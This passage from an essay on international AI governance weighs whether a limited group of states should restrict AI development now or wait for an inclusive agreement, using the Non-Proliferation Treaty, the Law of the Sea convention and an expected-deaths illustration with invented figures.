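Critics of the middle position worry that temporary restrictions will become permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, although the five countries it recognised as nuclear powers still had their weapons, as they do today. Many of the other members agreed because they felt safer with the treaty than without it, but the extension also meant that the other members gave up much of the bargaining power that the approaching deadline had given them.

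AI could make the problem worse. If members kept developing their own systems while restricting everyone else, their lead would grow, and a state with superintelligence might never have to share power again. A promise to include the others later would then depend entirely on the members' goodwill.

Supporters of acting first worry more about delay. "The door is still open," Guterres said in Geneva in July, adding that it would not stay open long, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance*. Universal agreements are slow. Governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, finishing in 1982, and it took another twelve years to come into force, whereas a developer can build a data centre in months.

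The harm from delay depends on how dangerous the holdout's project is. Suppose, using invented figures, that a limited group could stop the project today and an inclusive body could do so in four years. If the project has a 0.5 percent chance of causing extinction each year, waiting leads to about 160 million expected deaths and would be very hard to justify. If the holdout is so far behind that the yearly chance is one in 100 million, waiting leads to about 320 expected deaths. Members then have time to include everyone and can't use urgency as an excuse for acting alone.

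The two mistakes also differ in how easily people could correct them. A later government can end an unfair restriction and compensate the people who suffered under it, but nobody can reverse an extinction. This favours restricting first when the danger is serious, so long as members have stopped too. If they have not, their growing lead might also be impossible to reverse, and the same argument would count against them as well.

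Members of an agreement to limit AI would have an interest in always judging the danger too urgent to include other countries first. They could show good faith by starting to include those countries before any had refused to join. No agreement exists yet for them to refuse, and there is no text that they would have to accept as it stands. If the United States and China began negotiations next year, they could easily invite Kenya, Brazil and India to the first meeting.
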